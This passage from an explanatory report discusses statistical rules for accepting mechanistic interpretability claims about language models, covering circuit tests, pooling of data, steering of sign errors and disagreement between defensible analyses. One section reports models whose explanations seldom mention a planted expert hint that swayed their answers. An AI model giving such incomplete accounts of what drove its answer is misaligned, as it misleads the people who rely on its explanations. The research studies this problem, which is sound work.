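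The high accuracy inside a group is weak evidence because the search selects inputs for which the swaps succeed. This is the reverse of searching for the worst slice, and it makes the results optimistic. The test on new inputs is more informative. In the Gemma task, a simple rule based on position selected new inputs with 90% accuracy, and 81% of the pairs were linked. A classifier using the model's internal features reached 98% and 97%, but such features are harder to turn into a claim that a reader can check.

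The 98% language result is also weak evidence that the mechanism is right, because swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged. A location that stored nothing about language would therefore pass too. In all three tasks, the researchers kept only inputs that the model answers correctly, so the method cannot show whether a mechanism explains errors.

This kind of search helps researchers find a missing variable, as in the logic puzzle, or propose a narrower claim. As with any slice found by search, they should then test the narrower claim on new inputs that fit a written description of the slice.

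### Acceptance rules for mechanistic claims

Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set a formal rule for accepting a mechanism by treating claims about circuits as statistical hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues summarise their tests as covering three properties: whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it is minimal, with no unnecessary parts. To support a claim that it has all three, a circuit must pass every test. As with safety claims, a test is easier to pass with few prompts if its null hypothesis is that the circuit has the property.

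In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) uses a strict rule to judge whether a model that explains its answer reuses the computation that produced it. Each multiple-choice question included a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models, but their explanations seldom mentioned the expert.

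Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction, meaning a pattern of activation, that encodes which option the expert named. The experiment removed this pattern or replaced it with the pattern for another option, and measured the effect on the start of the explanation. Two control directions went through the same procedure. One came from the same fitting method with scrambled labels, and the other was random but had similar geometry. A model passed only if three conditions held together:

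- the 95% interval for the effect excluded zero;
- the control reproduced less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of the 95% interval for that share;
- the interval for the control's own effect stayed within 10% of the effect of actually changing the sentence, in either direction.

Eftekharizadeh reported the models separately, without pooling them, and did not let a success in one model or measurement offset a failure in another. All three models failed, for different reasons. Qwen3-1.7B showed no effect distinguishable from zero. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the pattern had a detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01% of the effect of changing the sentence, and the edits to the model differed in size between the tested direction and the controls. Llama-3.2-3B showed the largest effect, well above that of the random direction, but the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced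 61% to 76% of it.

An average over the three models would have mostly reflected the Llama effect and hidden that most of this effect was unrelated to the expert's choice. Reporting each model separately also helps researchers decide what to fix, since a missing effect and a confounded one require different experiments. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these tests do not establish reuse, because the models might reuse the information through a route the experiment did not test.

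A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure when the pattern was replaced. Eftekharizadeh tested it after the others and warns that the edits again differed in size. One pass among several models and two interventions supports at most the claim that reuse happens in at least one case, and even that would need a correction for the number of attempts.

Strict rules can also fail by rejecting everything. In a small 2026 study, the independent researcher Ali Uyar required several conditions to hold at once, and the rule rejected even the mechanism Uyar had planted. Each added condition lowers the chance that a true mechanism passes them all. A rule that rejects a mechanism known to be present has too little power for its rejection of an unknown one to be informative. Researchers should therefore test a rule on planted mechanisms first and report how often it accepts them.

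A rule may reject a planted mechanism because the mechanism was defined differently for the rule than for the planting. Miller and colleagues studied tiny models compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits are known. Three automated methods had earlier failed to recover these circuits fully. The list of correct connections assumed an ablation that sets activations to zero, whereas the methods replaced activations with those from another prompt. One connection carried only information about word positions, which is the same in every prompt, so replacing it changed nothing. When the list and the methods used the same kind of ablation, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

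### Which data can be combined

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, pool some of their data and keep the rest separate. They studied five models that sometimes write a wrong plus or minus sign partway through an otherwise correct 4×4 determinant or integration by parts. They identified late layers that push towards a sign, then subtracted the activation pattern for "minus" at those layers to see whether wrongly written minus signs would flip.

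The researchers used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the pattern and the criteria for success, and fixed these choices before scoring 2,253 new cases. For this reason, they consider the interventions valid on both sets, and most of their figures combine the two. However, they treat the new cases as the confirmatory evidence. The table shows the share of wrongly written minus signs that flipped in the combined data, except for Llama on determinants, where the figure covers only the new cases.

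| Model | Determinants | Integration by parts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 54% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 81% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 37% |

Fixing the choices protects only the new cases. The first 1,000 helped to determine the layers and the pattern, so their results could be too favourable. The sign-flipping results seem little affected. In Llama on integration by parts, 13 of 14 new cases flipped, compared with 8 of 12 earlier ones. In another experiment, which removed the influence of five layers at once, the researchers report a large effect for Gemma in the earlier cases, but Gemma is not among the models with large effects in the new ones. Studies should therefore always report results from new cases separately, even if they also give a combined figure.

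The researchers report all their main results separately for the two tasks, but pool them for a few counts, such as how often a random pattern flipped a sign (1 of 923 cases). They give no general rule against pooling the tasks, but their findings show a reason not to. One layer in Gemma pushed towards minus on determinant errors, whatever sign the model was writing, but on integration by parts it supported whichever sign the model was writing. Averaging over the tasks would make the layer's role look weak, when it has a different role in each task. The researchers conclude that a claim about where a mechanism is located must name the task.

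Pooling all ten combinations of model and task would give a flip rate of about 32% and hide the near-total failure in Phi-4. The pooled rate would also leave out the intervention's effect on correct answers. In Llama, the same intervention changed 95% of correctly written minus signs on determinants, so it removes minus signs in general rather than repairing errors.

### When the choice of analysis changes the conclusion

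The criteria so far assume that everyone analyses the prompts in the same way. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested what happens when researchers make different but defensible choices. The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, and varied seven choices, including the method for finding the circuit, the kind of ablation, the evaluation metric and the wording of the prompts. Every option came from published software or research. Mahale registered the plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations. (There would have been 18,480, but one of the seven discovery methods did not run.)

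A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how large the circuit is. The study is motivated by European rules that require providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work. Such a statement is of little use if a second analyst would file a different one. In 52% of the combinations, no circuit met the rule for choosing a size. The remaining 7,561 combinations produced nine different statements, and the statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of these combinations.

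The disagreement was substantive. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, described a widely distributed circuit in the early layers, while the second most common, from 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

Mahale then calculated how often pairs would still disagree if all analysts made the same choice on one point.

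| What all analysts hold fixed | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Which prompts they sample | 73.1% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Kind of ablation | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The second and third rows show why neither a pooled nor a worst-slice criterion over prompts solves the problem: both address differences between prompts, which account for less than one percentage point of the disagreement here. With more prompts, analysts would measure their own results more precisely but still disagree. A circuit may pass in every template under one kind of ablation and fail under another. Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task. Setting activations to zero tests whether the circuit also contains the mechanism that decides to output a name, while replacing them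 with averages tests only the choice between names.

Pooling the analyses can also mislead. Over all circuit sizes, statements from discovered circuits disagreed more often than statements from random circuits of matching sizes (73.2% against 67.7%). Among circuits of equal size, the order reversed, with rates of 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. This resembles Simpson's paradox, with circuit size as the slice. Very large random circuits touch every component of the model and so always produce the same statement, which lowers their pooled rate.

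A worst-case rule over analyses would accept only statements that every defensible analysis supports. In these data, even a statement that names only the early, middle or late layers would fail, since 47.9% of the combinations point to early layers and 43.6% to late ones. Mahale proposes a less strict rule that accepts a statement if at least 80%, 90% or 95% of the defensible analyses agree on it, depending on how much disagreement the regulator tolerates. No statement in the study reached 80%. The highest agreement was 72.9%, for a simple statement written for people affected by an AI system's decision.

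That rule shares a weakness with any average: its result depends on the weights. The 73.2% counts every combination equally, whereas real analysts may favour a few. One metric accounts for 52% of the surviving combinations only because the others more often produced no circuit. The 73.2% is therefore not the probability that two practising researchers would disagree, and it comes from one small model and one task. Still, more than a quarter of pairs named different layers even when size was held fixed and left out of the statement. Choosing the analysis in advance stops a researcher from picking the most convenient result, but a colleague who chose another defensible analysis in advance could still reach the opposite conclusion.
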